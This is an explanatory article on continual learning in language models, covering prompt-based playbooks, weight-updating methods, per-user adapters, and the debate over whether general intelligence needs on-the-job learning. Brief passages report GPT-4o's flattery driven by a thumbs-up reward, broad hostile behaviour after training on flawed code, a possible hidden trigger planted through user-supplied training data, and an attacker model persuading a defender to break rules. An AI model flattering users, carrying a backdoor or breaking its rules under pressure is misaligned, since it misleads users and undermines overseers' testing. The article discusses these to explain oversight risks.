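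The first experiment used three unrelated tasks: using software tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions. GEPA improved the model's accuracy on finance by almost 40 per cent, but adapting the prompt to biology removed nearly all of that gain. ACE showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Only one method, which trained the weights, left the model at least as good on all three tasks as it was at the start.

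An agent with fixed weights could avoid this forgetting by saving its finance prompt and loading it again for the next financial question. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested a similar idea on program repair. In one comparison, retrieving only lessons from the same family of tasks raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In another, over 27 sequences, keeping a separate memory for each family beat a shared memory by 0.063 and a memory that was never updated by 0.055, so sharing was slightly worse than never updating the memory. Separate memories work only if the agent can tell which family a new task belongs to.

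The next experiment in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* used facts that had changed on Wikipedia from month to month. GEPA learned the new facts best, scoring 0.24 out of 1 by the end, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. It chose prompts only by how well they did on new facts, so it could keep a prompt that did worse on unchanged ones. Testing each new prompt on unchanged facts as well might reduce this loss.

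Predicting share prices was harder. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share would rise or fall over the next 30 days. A single report contains little evidence about this, and a pattern that holds one year may disappear the next. Both text-based methods did worse on future years. GEPA wrote general advice about financial analysis, and ACE fitted past years better but found nothing that carried over. Several methods that compressed the context or trained the weights did better on future years.

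The text-based approach worked in a Gmail-like app on tasks where each step depended on the last, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. An ACE playbook raised the larger Qwen-32B's success on three-step tasks from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. The playbook helped at every task length tested, though success was close to zero by ten steps.

A faint pattern across many financial reports is harder to write down than a procedure for handling labels. The results for Qwen3-8B do not set a general limit, because a larger model might write better notes about those reports, as Fable 5 did in Anthropic's tests. But Pathways AI points out that even careful interviews with human experts usually fail to get most of their tacit knowledge into words. Asawa expects developers to fix many failures of context management, but told Snorkel AI that learning by changing the weights will eventually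 go further.

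## Learning from experience by changing the weights

Changing the weights could preserve skills that are hard to put into notes, but it can also damage the model's other knowledge, which is stored in the same weights. Researchers have tried to limit this damage with gentler updates, updates to only a few weights, and networks whose parts change at different speeds.

### Staying close to the original model

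The usual way to teach a trained model something new is supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate answers that someone else wrote. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared this with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested unrelated abilities such as general knowledge and programming. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare ones that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

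The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over the new task's prompts x:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) ln (π₀(y|x) / π(y|x))

The sum covers every possible answer y. The divergence is zero if both models give each answer the same probability. It grows large when the trained model rarely gives an answer that the original model often gave.

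In one experiment, a small network was shown a handwritten digit and had to answer with any even digit if the image was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. Suppose the network is shown a 4 and gives "4" a probability of 60 per cent, "8" 10 per cent and the odd digits 30 per cent. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers, so it might raise them in proportion, to about 85 and 14 per cent, and leave 1 per cent for the odd digits, which gives a divergence of 0.78. Supervised training could instead label the image "8", which is also correct. If that raises "8" to 98 per cent and leaves 1 per cent each for "4" and the odd digits, the divergence is 3.25. Both networks are right 99 per cent of the time, but the second has changed much more.

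In this experiment, the divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the method used. In the language models it explained 71 per cent. The amount the weights changed was a poorer predictor. Even when the researchers gave more importance to changes in weights that mattered for the old task, as elastic weight consolidation does, this measure explained only 58 per cent of the variation in the small network.

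In reinforcement learning, unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on its own answers and learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, and it forgot as little as with full reinforcement learning. A method that used right and wrong answers from other sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning. So the reduced forgetting came from training on the model's own text.

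Training a model on its own text also limits what it can learn. If a client has moved to another bank, an agent won't discover the new account number by guessing.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, get around this by using the model as its own teacher. The teacher sees a question together with a demonstration of a good answer. The student, which is the same model without the demonstration, writes its own answer. At every token, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. With c for the demonstration and θ for the student's weights, the basic quantity to minimise is

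KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c))

although swapping the two distributions worked better in practice. The student practises on its own text, as in reinforcement learning, but gets feedback on every token instead of one verdict per attempt.

In the example of the failing tests, the teacher could read a note about UTC while the student worked without it. After enough practice, the student might handle times correctly without the note. An agent could use this method to keep what it had worked out by long reasoning in an earlier session. However, the experiments used expert demonstrations and did not test whether an agent's own notes would be good enough.

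Demonstrations made the model a good teacher. On tool-use tasks, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 42 per cent of the time alone and 100 per cent of the time with a demonstration. When the model learned tool use, chemistry and medical reasoning one after another, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, whereas with supervised fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training moved to the next.

The same model also learned from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining. Some questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025.

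| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in the context window | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation taught the model facts that it could use in new ways, but the untrained model did slightly better when given the right article. For plain facts, then, the main advantage of changing the weights is that the system doesn't have to find the article.

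Self-distillation also preserved long reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, was trained on medical answers that included no reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning cut its average response from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens and its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent. Self-distillation shortened the average response only to 4,180 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7 per cent.

Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long, and the model still forgets some of what it knew. How well it works also depends on how well the model learns from its context. On chemistry questions, self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but four points better in one with 7 billion and seven points better in one with 14 billion. If that trend continues, self-distillation would suit the leading models well, but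 the experiments didn't go beyond 14 billion weights.

### Changing only a few weights

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) reduced interference by storing new facts in weights that the model rarely uses for anything else. They replaced part of one middle layer of a model with 1.3 billion weights with a memory of a million slots. Each token uses only a few dozen slots in each of four parallel look-ups.

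Some slots that a new fact activates also serve general purposes, such as grammar, and changing those would do widespread damage. The method therefore gives each slot i a score:

score(i) = (share of the current look-ups that use i) × ln((B + 1) / (B_i + 1))

B is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample, and B_i is how many of them used slot i. Search engines use nearly the same formula to find the words that distinguish one document from others. Suppose the sample has 1,000 batches. A slot that receives 2 per cent of the current look-ups but is used in 900 of the batches scores 0.002. A slot that receives 0.5 per cent and is used in only three batches scores 0.028, so it is a much better place for the new fact. Training changes the 500 highest-scoring slots and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

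The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time. Its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89 per cent when training changed all the weights. It fell by 71 per cent with LoRA, a common method that freezes the model and trains a small adapter, and by 11 per cent with sparse updates. The model learned the new facts at least as well with sparse updates as with the other two methods.

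Lin and colleagues tested only factual learning. A skill such as debugging may depend on many parts of a network at once, and it is unclear whether a few hundred slots could hold it. Their model also had its memory layer from the start of pretraining, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such layers to existing models and again found fast learning with little forgetting. Training all the weights instead taught the models little and badly damaged their arithmetic.

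### Models that write their own training data

Training a model directly on a text can teach it very little of the text's content, as happened with the disaster articles. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model learns to turn a text into better training material.

The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", for example a list of the passage's implications. The software fine-tunes a copy of the model on both, then tests the copy with questions about the passage without showing it the text. Reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that lead to the best answers, so the model gradually learns to write self-edits that help it learn.

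Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly before any training, and 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. Adding implications of the passage that the model had written itself raised this to 39.7 per cent, and after SEAL's reinforcement learning it reached 47.0 per cent. Training on material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3 per cent. When the model learned 200 passages together, SEAL reached 43.8 per cent.

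SEAL is slow to train because each reward requires fine-tuning and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage would take two to three hours if these runs were done one after another. Every passage also needs a set of questions with known answers, which an agent at work would rarely have. When the model applied one self-edit after another, it gradually forgot earlier passages.

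According to *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a self-edit could be any program that changes the system, including its harness. In practice, both that project and SEAL limited self-edits to training data and training settings. The model can choose what it trains on and, in some tasks, the learning rate, but it can't invent a new learning method.

### Twenty facts in a row

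An agent that learns on the job has to apply each update to weights that earlier updates have already changed. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this by teaching Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a small LoRA adapter on each fact and merged it into the weights before teaching the next one.

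They compared two kinds of training data. The first repeated the fact in two fixed formats. The second used 24 varied examples that reworded the fact, asked about it, drew a consequence from it or contrasted it with common knowledge. The test questions required the model to use the facts as well as recall them, for example to work out whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

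After all twenty updates, the model correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the first nineteen facts when trained with repetition and 46 per cent when trained with varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 3 and 37 per cent.

To test whether varied examples make a fact last longer, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more, using either repetition or varied examples at each stage. How well the model retained the first fact depended on how it learned the later ones. When the later facts were taught by repetition, the model answered 8 to 9 per cent of questions about the first fact, however it had learned that fact. When they were taught with varied examples, it answered 44 to 48 per cent. Repeating one sentence also changed the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, which fits the finding in *RL's Razor*.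 The experiment did not hold the size of the updates equal, so variety itself may not explain the difference.

With self-distillation, in which the student writes its own answers, the model kept only 27 or 31 per cent here, depending on the version, compared with 46 per cent for supervised fine-tuning on varied examples. The model's size may be one reason, since self-distillation had also done worse than supervised fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights. The supervised model also had the advantage of training on complete answers written by Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model.

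Some of the forgotten facts left a trace. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition. The experimenters compared the log-probability the model gave to a plain statement of the fact before learning it, just after, and at the end. In the median case, 69 per cent of the original increase remained. For example, if learning had raised the log-probability from −40 to −10, it would have ended at about −19. More than two thirds of the wrong answers contained something from a fact the model learned later, so newer facts may have interfered with recall of older ones.

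This suggests that some forgotten facts are still in the weights but the model fails to retrieve them, and that a small amount of practice might restore access. The evidence is indirect, because a model can assign a higher probability to a sentence without being able to answer questions based on it, and the experimenters did not try to recover the facts.

After twenty updates with varied examples, the model's score on 100 unrelated questions, mostly mathematics and general knowledge, also fell from 81 to 62 per cent. Twenty facts of one sentence each would fit in a few hundred tokens of notes. When the experimenters put each fact back into the prompt, even the damaged model answered 77 per cent of the harder questions correctly. For a small model and a short list of facts, notes are clearly the better choice. The test was severe, though, because most of the facts contradicted what the model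 had learned in pretraining.

### Learning from attempts in live use

A deployed agent usually has no demonstrations or prepared facts to learn from, only its own attempts and some sign of how they went. During training, DeepSeek-R1 attempted each problem 16 times, but a deployed agent can't serve the same customer 16 times to see which approach works best.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", describes a system that learns from one attempt at each task. While the agent works, the system stores each attempt with its reward. A second process repeatedly trains a small adapter on these stored attempts and loads the new version into the running service. Attempts are scarce, so the system uses each one in many updates. Too much reuse caused problems because the old attempts came from a model that behaved differently from the current one.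 With one algorithm, results improved as the system kept attempts for longer, up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50.

In the test, Qwen3-8B (the defender) had to obey complicated rules while another model (the attacker) tried to persuade it to break them. Before any learning began, the attacker had cut the defender's success rate from 54 to 27 per cent. The defender then went through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and the attacker changed its tactics as the defender improved.

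| How the defender learned | Success on groups it had not yet reached | Success on all groups at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from earlier scenarios in its context | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| Conventional reinforcement learning (PPO) | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with self-distillation | 61.2% | 75.2% |

The first column of results is the better test of skill, since the model had not trained on those scenarios. The model improved greatly after a hundred attempts, far fewer than the 5.3 million used to train DeepSeek's first reasoning model. However, CLaaS taught one narrow habit, and a program could check whether the model had obeyed the rules. The comparison with in-context learning is also weak, because the examples left the defender slightly worse than it was with no help, and Fallah and colleagues did not try a playbook of carefully chosen lessons. They measured forgetting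 only on earlier scenarios of the same kind, so we don't know whether the model lost unrelated abilities.

At least one commercial product learns from live use on a much larger scale. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. In September 2025, Cursor explained that it trains the model on these choices and releases new versions several times a day. It gave an example of a reward scheme with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

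0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should speak up only when it expects at least a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher.

This counts as continual learning, but all users share one model, so it learns what programmers in general accept rather than what one programmer's project requires. The task also suits the method unusually well, because each attempt takes a moment and hundreds of millions of requests arrive every day. An agent that spends a week on a legal case gets far less feedback.

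### Networks that change as they read

Test-time training, unlike fine-tuning, needs no separate training process. As the model reads, it updates only the weights of a small network within it that serves as a memory.

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, developed a version of this at Google. As in attention, the model computes a key k_t and a value v_t from each token. The memory M learns to return the value when it receives the key, and its error is

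ℓ = ‖M(k_t) − v_t‖²

After each token, the memory's weights change according to

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

The gradient ∇ℓ measures how wrong the memory was, which Behrouz and colleagues call surprise. θ_t sets how much the memory changes in response. η_t carries some of the previous change forward, so that the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising event. α_t erases part of the old contents to make room. The model computes θ_t, η_t and α_t from the current token, and learns how to do this during pretraining.

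Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at zero, and the text repeatedly pairs a key of 1 with a value of 2. With θ = 0.25 and no forgetting or carry-over, the first token has a gradient of −4 and raises the memory to 1. The second has a gradient of −2 and raises it to 1.5. Each repetition is less surprising, so it changes the memory less.

*Decision Titan* (2026) reports that test-time training with forgetting and carry-over was better than earlier versions at finding facts hidden in long texts. Titans handled texts of more than two million tokens, but the models had only 170 to 760 million weights. Google released no code with the paper, and *Titans Revisited* (2025) found the results hard to reproduce because the description left out several design choices.

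Titans updates its memory with each token, so it can carry a result forward as it reads. Behrouz and colleagues state a theorem that it can solve problems beyond TC⁰, the limit for a transformer in a single pass. A model like this could do some of its step-by-step reasoning without writing it out as a chain of thought.

Google's next design extends the idea to parts that change at different speeds. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, point out that an ordinary transformer has only two extremes. Attention responds to each new token, while the feedforward blocks, which store much of what the model learned in pretraining, never change after release. Their model, Hope, combines a version of the Titans memory with a series of feedforward blocks. A block with period C keeps its weights θ fixed for C tokens and then makes one update from everything it has just read:

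θ_new = θ_old − Σ_t η_t ∇L(θ_old; x_t), summed over the last C tokens

L is the model's error at its task, such as predicting the next token, and η_t is the step size. Over a text of 100,000 tokens, a block with a period of 512 would update 195 times and one with a period of 16,384 would update six times. The fast block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned. The slow block changes little and can still hold what the fast one has overwritten, much like the neocortex in the theory of complementary learning systems.

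In one experiment, models learned two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the context and then translated both into English. An ordinary model that learned one language after the other lost most of what it had gained. Hope with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the score the ordinary model had reached when it learned each language separately. Hope also scored 100 per cent on both test sets for parity, the coin-flip problem, while a transformer with no chain of thought scored 46 per cent on one and zero on the other.

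Hope was worse at exact recall. In texts of 16,000 tokens with several similar entries, it found the right one 15 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a comparable transformer. A variant that kept ordinary attention did as well as the transformer. Blocks that change at different speeds therefore seem more useful as an addition to attention than as a replacement for it.

These designs do not necessarily learn anything that lasts. According to *ATLAS* (2025), which describes another memory of this type, nothing typically carries over to a new context once the software clears the memory. A company could save the memory after each session and load it at the next, but this would carry the same risk of forgetting as any other update. Behrouz and colleagues write that forgetting is not "solved", because a network of limited size has to discard something to make room.

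| Method | Largest language model tested | What remains after the session |
|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | 14 billion weights | The changed weights |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 billion | The changed memory slots |
| SEAL | 7 billion | The changed weights |
| CLaaS | 8 billion | The adapter |
| Titans | 0.76 billion | Nothing, unless someone saves the memory |
| Hope | 8 billion, adapted from Llama 3 | Possibly the slower blocks, but no test covered later sessions |

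DeepSeek-V3 is almost 50 times as large as the biggest model in the table. Some of these methods may work better at that scale, but the results so far can't show whether they do.

### A different model for every user

A company that serves one model to everybody can process many users' requests together. The hardware reads the weights from memory once and uses them to produce a token for each user. If everyone has a different model, the hardware has to read a different set of weights for each user.

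Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 GB at two bytes per weight. To produce one token for each of 100 users, the hardware reads 140 GB if they share the weights, and 14,000 GB if each has a separate copy. Giving each user an adapter instead of a separate copy greatly reduces this. A rank-16 adapter of the kind O'Neill and colleagues used would add about 207 million weights to this model, or 0.41 GB, so a hundred of them would raise the total by 30 per cent, to about 181 GB. Each adapter takes about as much memory as the cached keys and values of 1,300 tokens, so storing what a model has learned about a user in an adapter can take less memory than keeping a long conversation in the context window.

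Personal weights also make caching less useful. Cached keys and values depend on the weights, so an update makes them out of date, and users with different adapters can't share the cache for a common set of instructions. Cached input is much cheaper than uncached input, so losing the cache could matter more than the size of the adapter. Training also needs hardware, and the CLaaS experiment used one processor to run the model and a second to train it.

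### Bad feedback and private data

Users rarely explain what an agent did wrong, and the feedback they do give may mislead it. A customer may be pleased with a wrong answer, or a programmer may accept code with a bug that appears a month later. A model that learns from approval can also find easy ways to earn approval. Under Cursor's example scheme, fixing an obvious typo earns the same reward as a difficult change that saves an hour.

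OpenAI met this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had tested this update before releasing it, but a system that updated itself every few hours could drift in the same direction without anyone checking it.

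A shared model that learned from one client's files might also reveal personal data from them to another client, because language models can memorise parts of their training data. Separate adapters would prevent most of these leaks, but would also stop a lesson learned in one office from helping anyone else.

Deleting information from weights is harder than deleting a note. The twenty-facts experiment showed that a model can fail every question about a fact and still assign a raised probability to a sentence stating it. O'Neill and colleagues also cite work in which researchers recovered supposedly deleted facts by rephrasing the question or examining the model's internal activity. The most dependable way for a company to erase information at a client's request is to discard the adapter, go back to an earlier version and train again without that client's data.

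### Testing a model that keeps changing

Developers test a model before they release it, and the results apply to that set of weights. Even narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to the code.

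A company that updates one shared model several times a day can run automatic tests on each version and go back to the last good one if a score drops. It can't repeat weeks of expert testing for each version. With a million personal adapters, even a basic set of automatic tests that took one minute per adapter would need nearly two years of computer time to test them all once.

The KL divergence is an easy first check, because a developer can calculate it during training without any data from old tasks. A company could hold any update that changed the model's answers too much for closer testing. But the divergence is an average over ordinary prompts from the new task. An update could leave the model's answers to those prompts almost unchanged and still teach it to do something dangerous when a rare phrase appears. A hostile user who supplied the training data might try to cause this.

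Notes are easier to supervise than weight changes. A person or a second model can read them and remove a false or malicious entry, and the weights are still the ones the developer tested. Notes may still change how the agent behaves, so they need checks too. A company can therefore reasonably keep the weights fixed even where changing them would teach the agent more.

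## The argument that general intelligence requires continual learning

A company that keeps its model's weights fixed gives up some learning in exchange for safety and lower costs. Whether it also gives up on general intelligence depends on what people learn at work and how much of that a model could get in other ways. Dwarkesh Patel has made the best-known case that it does, in essays that appeared between June 2025 and June 2026. The argument comes down to four claims:

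1. Most valuable work depends on local knowledge that people pick up on the job and rarely write down.
2. Training before release can't supply this knowledge, because nobody can simulate most jobs well enough for a model to practise them.
3. A context window and notes can't hold enough of it.
4. A general worker therefore has to keep learning after release, and the lessons have to go back into its weights.

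Claims 1 to 3 are empirical. Claim 4 follows from them only if changing the weights is the one way left to learn.

### Knowledge gained on the job

By June 2025, Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building language model tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he rated their work five out of ten. When he wrote an essay with a model, its drafts became useful after he rewrote a few paragraphs, but they were bad again at the start of the next session. Patel argued that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice. He predicted that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

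Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives an example of what he calls local knowledge. A biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem a model could easily learn. Patel answered that the right judgement depends on how that laboratory prepares its slides. The next small task would need another training run, and no laboratory would pay for one each time.

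Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that a lack of learning on the job was the main obstacle. In a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), Greenblatt pointed out that AI agents could not yet match what a software engineer does in three hours, mostly because they were bad agents or got confused. Since then, METR has measured time horizons of up to 27 hours. If general ability had been the only obstacle, agents should now be about as good at real work as at METR's tasks, but they are much worse at OpenAI's everyday research work. Either missing local knowledge or vaguer instructions would produce this gap.

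In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026), Dario Amodei offered programming as a counterexample. He said that users of Claude Code seldom complain that the model lacks a year's experience at their company, and that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer write any code. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the codebase serves as an external memory. Amodei replied that this supports his own point, because reading the code gives the model what a new employee might take six months to learn.

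They agree about code but disagree about how much of other jobs exists in a form that a model can read. Amodei expects a model to learn video editing for a particular channel by studying its past edits and interviews, reading what viewers write, and asking the staff questions. That would work for preferences visible in finished videos, but the files seldom record why an editor made a cut or which cuts were tried and rejected.

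Local knowledge clearly matters, but nobody has measured what share of it is missing from the files in different jobs. How much work models can take over without it also depends on whether we count tasks or jobs. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz predicts that with ten years to adapt, people could automate most current digital white-collar tasks using the systems of early 2026. Patel defines general intelligence as the ability to automate 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs completely. If a model can do nineteen of the twenty kinds of task in a job, most of the tasks are automated, but the company still needs a person for the twentieth.

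Patel and Mowshowitz explain slow adoption differently, so it doesn't settle the matter either. Patel thinks it shows that models lack important abilities, because a model that could do a job would be easier to take on than a new employee. It could read all of a company's messages in minutes, and the company could copy one that had proved itself. Mowshowitz thinks most people barely use what models can already do.

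### Skills that nobody can rehearse

AI laboratories train models on huge numbers of checkable tasks, hoping that the models will acquire general problem-solving skills and apply them to jobs they have never practised. Patel describes this approach in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) and argues that the tasks must be "grindable" as well as checkable. A task is grindable if a thousand copies of a model can attempt it from the same starting point, in a simulator that always responds in the same way.

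Programming is grindable because each copy of the model can have its own copy of the software. Buying something on Amazon is easy to check but not grindable, because Amazon would detect a thousand automated shoppers and block them. Developers can build imitations of Amazon or Gmail for models to practise on, but in mid-2026 this still took a lot of human labour. Patel thinks this helps explain why models had improved more slowly at using computers than at programming. As models get better at programming, he expects them to remove the problem by building the imitations themselves.

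Amodei says progress in computer use was not especially slow. Scores on the OSWorld benchmark rose from about 15 per cent to between 65 and 70 per cent in fifteen months. However, OSWorld's tasks run on virtual machines that testers can reset after each attempt, so Patel's theory would predict improvement there.

No simulator covers building a business, winning a court case or getting a candidate elected. Each takes months or years, and nobody can go back to the start and try something else. Suppose one way of launching a product succeeds 10 per cent of the time and another 12 per cent. A learner that saw only successes and failures would need about 3,800 launches of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

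People can't watch 7,600 product launches either, so successful founders must learn by responding to small signals along the way, reading about other companies and reasoning about causes. A model that could do the same would not need a simulator of the whole business. Mowshowitz similarly argues that an agent can split a tax return into short steps, such as finding a receipt or filling in a box, that a person or another model can check. This works less well for an election campaign, because even after a victory it may be unclear which decisions helped.

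Amodei also denies that a model has to practise every skill. He compares reinforcement learning with the early days of pretraining. GPT-1 did poorly on most kinds of text other than the narrow collection of fiction it learned from. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had trained it for, such as working out the trend in a list of house sizes and prices and continuing it. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise too as developers add more kinds of task.

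Patel thinks the laboratories' spending suggests that models are not about to start learning on the job. The laboratories pay for environments that teach models to use Excel and web browsers, which would be pointless if models could soon pick up these skills at work. But teaching Excel once could still be better than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools, which weakens his argument from spending, but he answers that teaching skills in advance doesn't help with those specific to one company.

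Patel also draws on Amodei's suggestion that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when the developer serves it with long ones. If skills don't carry over even from short contexts to long ones, Patel asks, how would they carry over from office exercises to founding a company? He concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, because Amodei was describing an engineering problem with an obvious remedy, which is to train on longer contexts. As Patel pointed out in the interview, though, the same amount of computation covers fewer examples when each one is longer.

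The evidence on how far this training generalises is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that training small models on mathematics improved some of their other abilities and damaged others. METR found that leading models can now handle much longer tasks, but mostly in software. As Patel says, whether such training could produce a good campaign manager is an open empirical question.

### How much data people and models need

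If a job offers few chances to practise, a worker has to learn a lot from each one. Patel argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* that people do this far better than models. A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, for 16 hours a day, takes in about 200 million words by age 18. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is about 50,000 times as much for a model trained on ten trillion tokens, and a million times as much for one trained on 200 trillion. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least a thousand times as much data, even counting the teenager's sixteen years of experience of the physical world.

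A common objection is that humans got much of their training from evolution. Amodei notes that a language model starts with random weights, while a newborn's brain already has a great deal of structure. He therefore places pretraining between evolution and a person's learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

Patel replies that the genome is far too small to contain a trained network. It has about three billion letters, which at two bits each makes 0.75 GB. A model with five trillion weights, his estimate for the leading models, takes up 10 TB at two bytes per weight, or about 13,000 times as much. He suggests that evolution found good settings and goals for the learning process. If so, part of the objection stands, because evolution supplied something that AI developers still have to find.

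Ilya Sutskever told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that evolution probably explains much of people's skill at vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. He thought it was less likely to explain skill at mathematics and programming, which are too recent. Because people still learn these reliably from few examples, he suggested that they have a better way of learning than current models do. But mathematics may draw on older abilities, such as tracking objects and working out causes, so evolution could still account for part of the gap between people and models.

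Bigger models also learn more from the same data, so perhaps the gap would close with size. Patel answers with the formula that Google DeepMind fitted in its 2022 work on the Chinchilla model. For a model with N weights trained on D tokens, the average error in predicting the next token is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E, A and B are constants, α is about 0.34 and β about 0.28. If a developer has balanced N and D to get the lowest error for the computation spent, then αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Making the model infinitely large removes the term with N. It then reaches the same error with a smaller amount of data D′, where

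D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β) ≈ 8.5

So unlimited model size would cut the data needed by a factor of about 8.5, far short of 50,000. The formula describes transformers trained in one way, so a different design could do better. That fits Patel's conclusion that scaling up current models would not reproduce the way people learn.

The gap in training may still matter less than it seems for common skills, because developers can spread the cost of training a model over billions of uses. If teaching a skill costs $10 million and a billion sessions use it, the cost is one cent per session. But if only one laboratory needs the skill for its slides, that laboratory would have to pay the whole $10 million. Developers can therefore afford inefficient training for common skills but not for the local ones that Patel has in mind.

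Those would need a model that learns quickly after its initial training, and the comparison with pretraining data doesn't measure how quickly a model does this. On ARC-AGI-3, models learn the rules of an unfamiliar game within a session. In the CLaaS experiment, a small model improved greatly at a narrow task after a hundred attempts. Greenblatt accepts that models learn less than people from each example and are worse at judging their own work, but he considers both differences a matter of degree and already shrinking.

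### What six months at work would require

Amodei thinks the existing methods of pretraining, reinforcement learning and in-context learning may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". The first two give a model broader knowledge than any person has. In-context learning does roughly what learning on the job does for people, though he calls it a little weaker and shorter-term. A million tokens is around 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Amodei says longer context windows require engineering work to train models on them and serve them, but face no fundamental barrier.

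Patel's test covers six months of work rather than 50 hours of reading. He told Amodei that context windows had grown quickly up to GPT-4 Turbo and then stayed about the same size for two years. At a million tokens per working day, the keys and values for six months would take up about 41 TB in a model like Llama 3.1 70B.

Others think a model wouldn't need to keep everything. Mowshowitz describes many of Patel's difficulties as a "skill issue", meaning that Patel could do much more with existing tools. To teach a model his writing style, Patel could give it earlier drafts with his corrections. To stop Claude Code from undoing an optimisation, he could explain the reason for it in a code comment. Mowshowitz adds that employers spend far more than a hundred hours training a person. He bets that Claude Opus 4.6 could do most of a video editor's tasks if it received as much human attention over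 six months as a new editor would. It would need someone's help to build up copious notes, and would still need some supervision.

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), Nathan Lambert argues that Patel is wrong to expect AI to learn the way people do. He compares the industry to aircraft designers who have stopped trying to build a bird and are turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a Boeing 737. Language models already pick up context quickly, and Lambert expects larger models with better memory features to learn continually in their own way. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly argues that context and memory can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes.

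The aeroplane comparison shows a different mechanism could work, but it doesn't show that notes are good enough. Patel thinks written summaries are too brittle for tacit knowledge outside programming, like the written instructions in his saxophone example. He also argues that human memory helps people generalise by compressing experience. In his view, a model that keeps every detail in its context is more like a person with an exceptional memory for nonsense syllables than an experienced worker.

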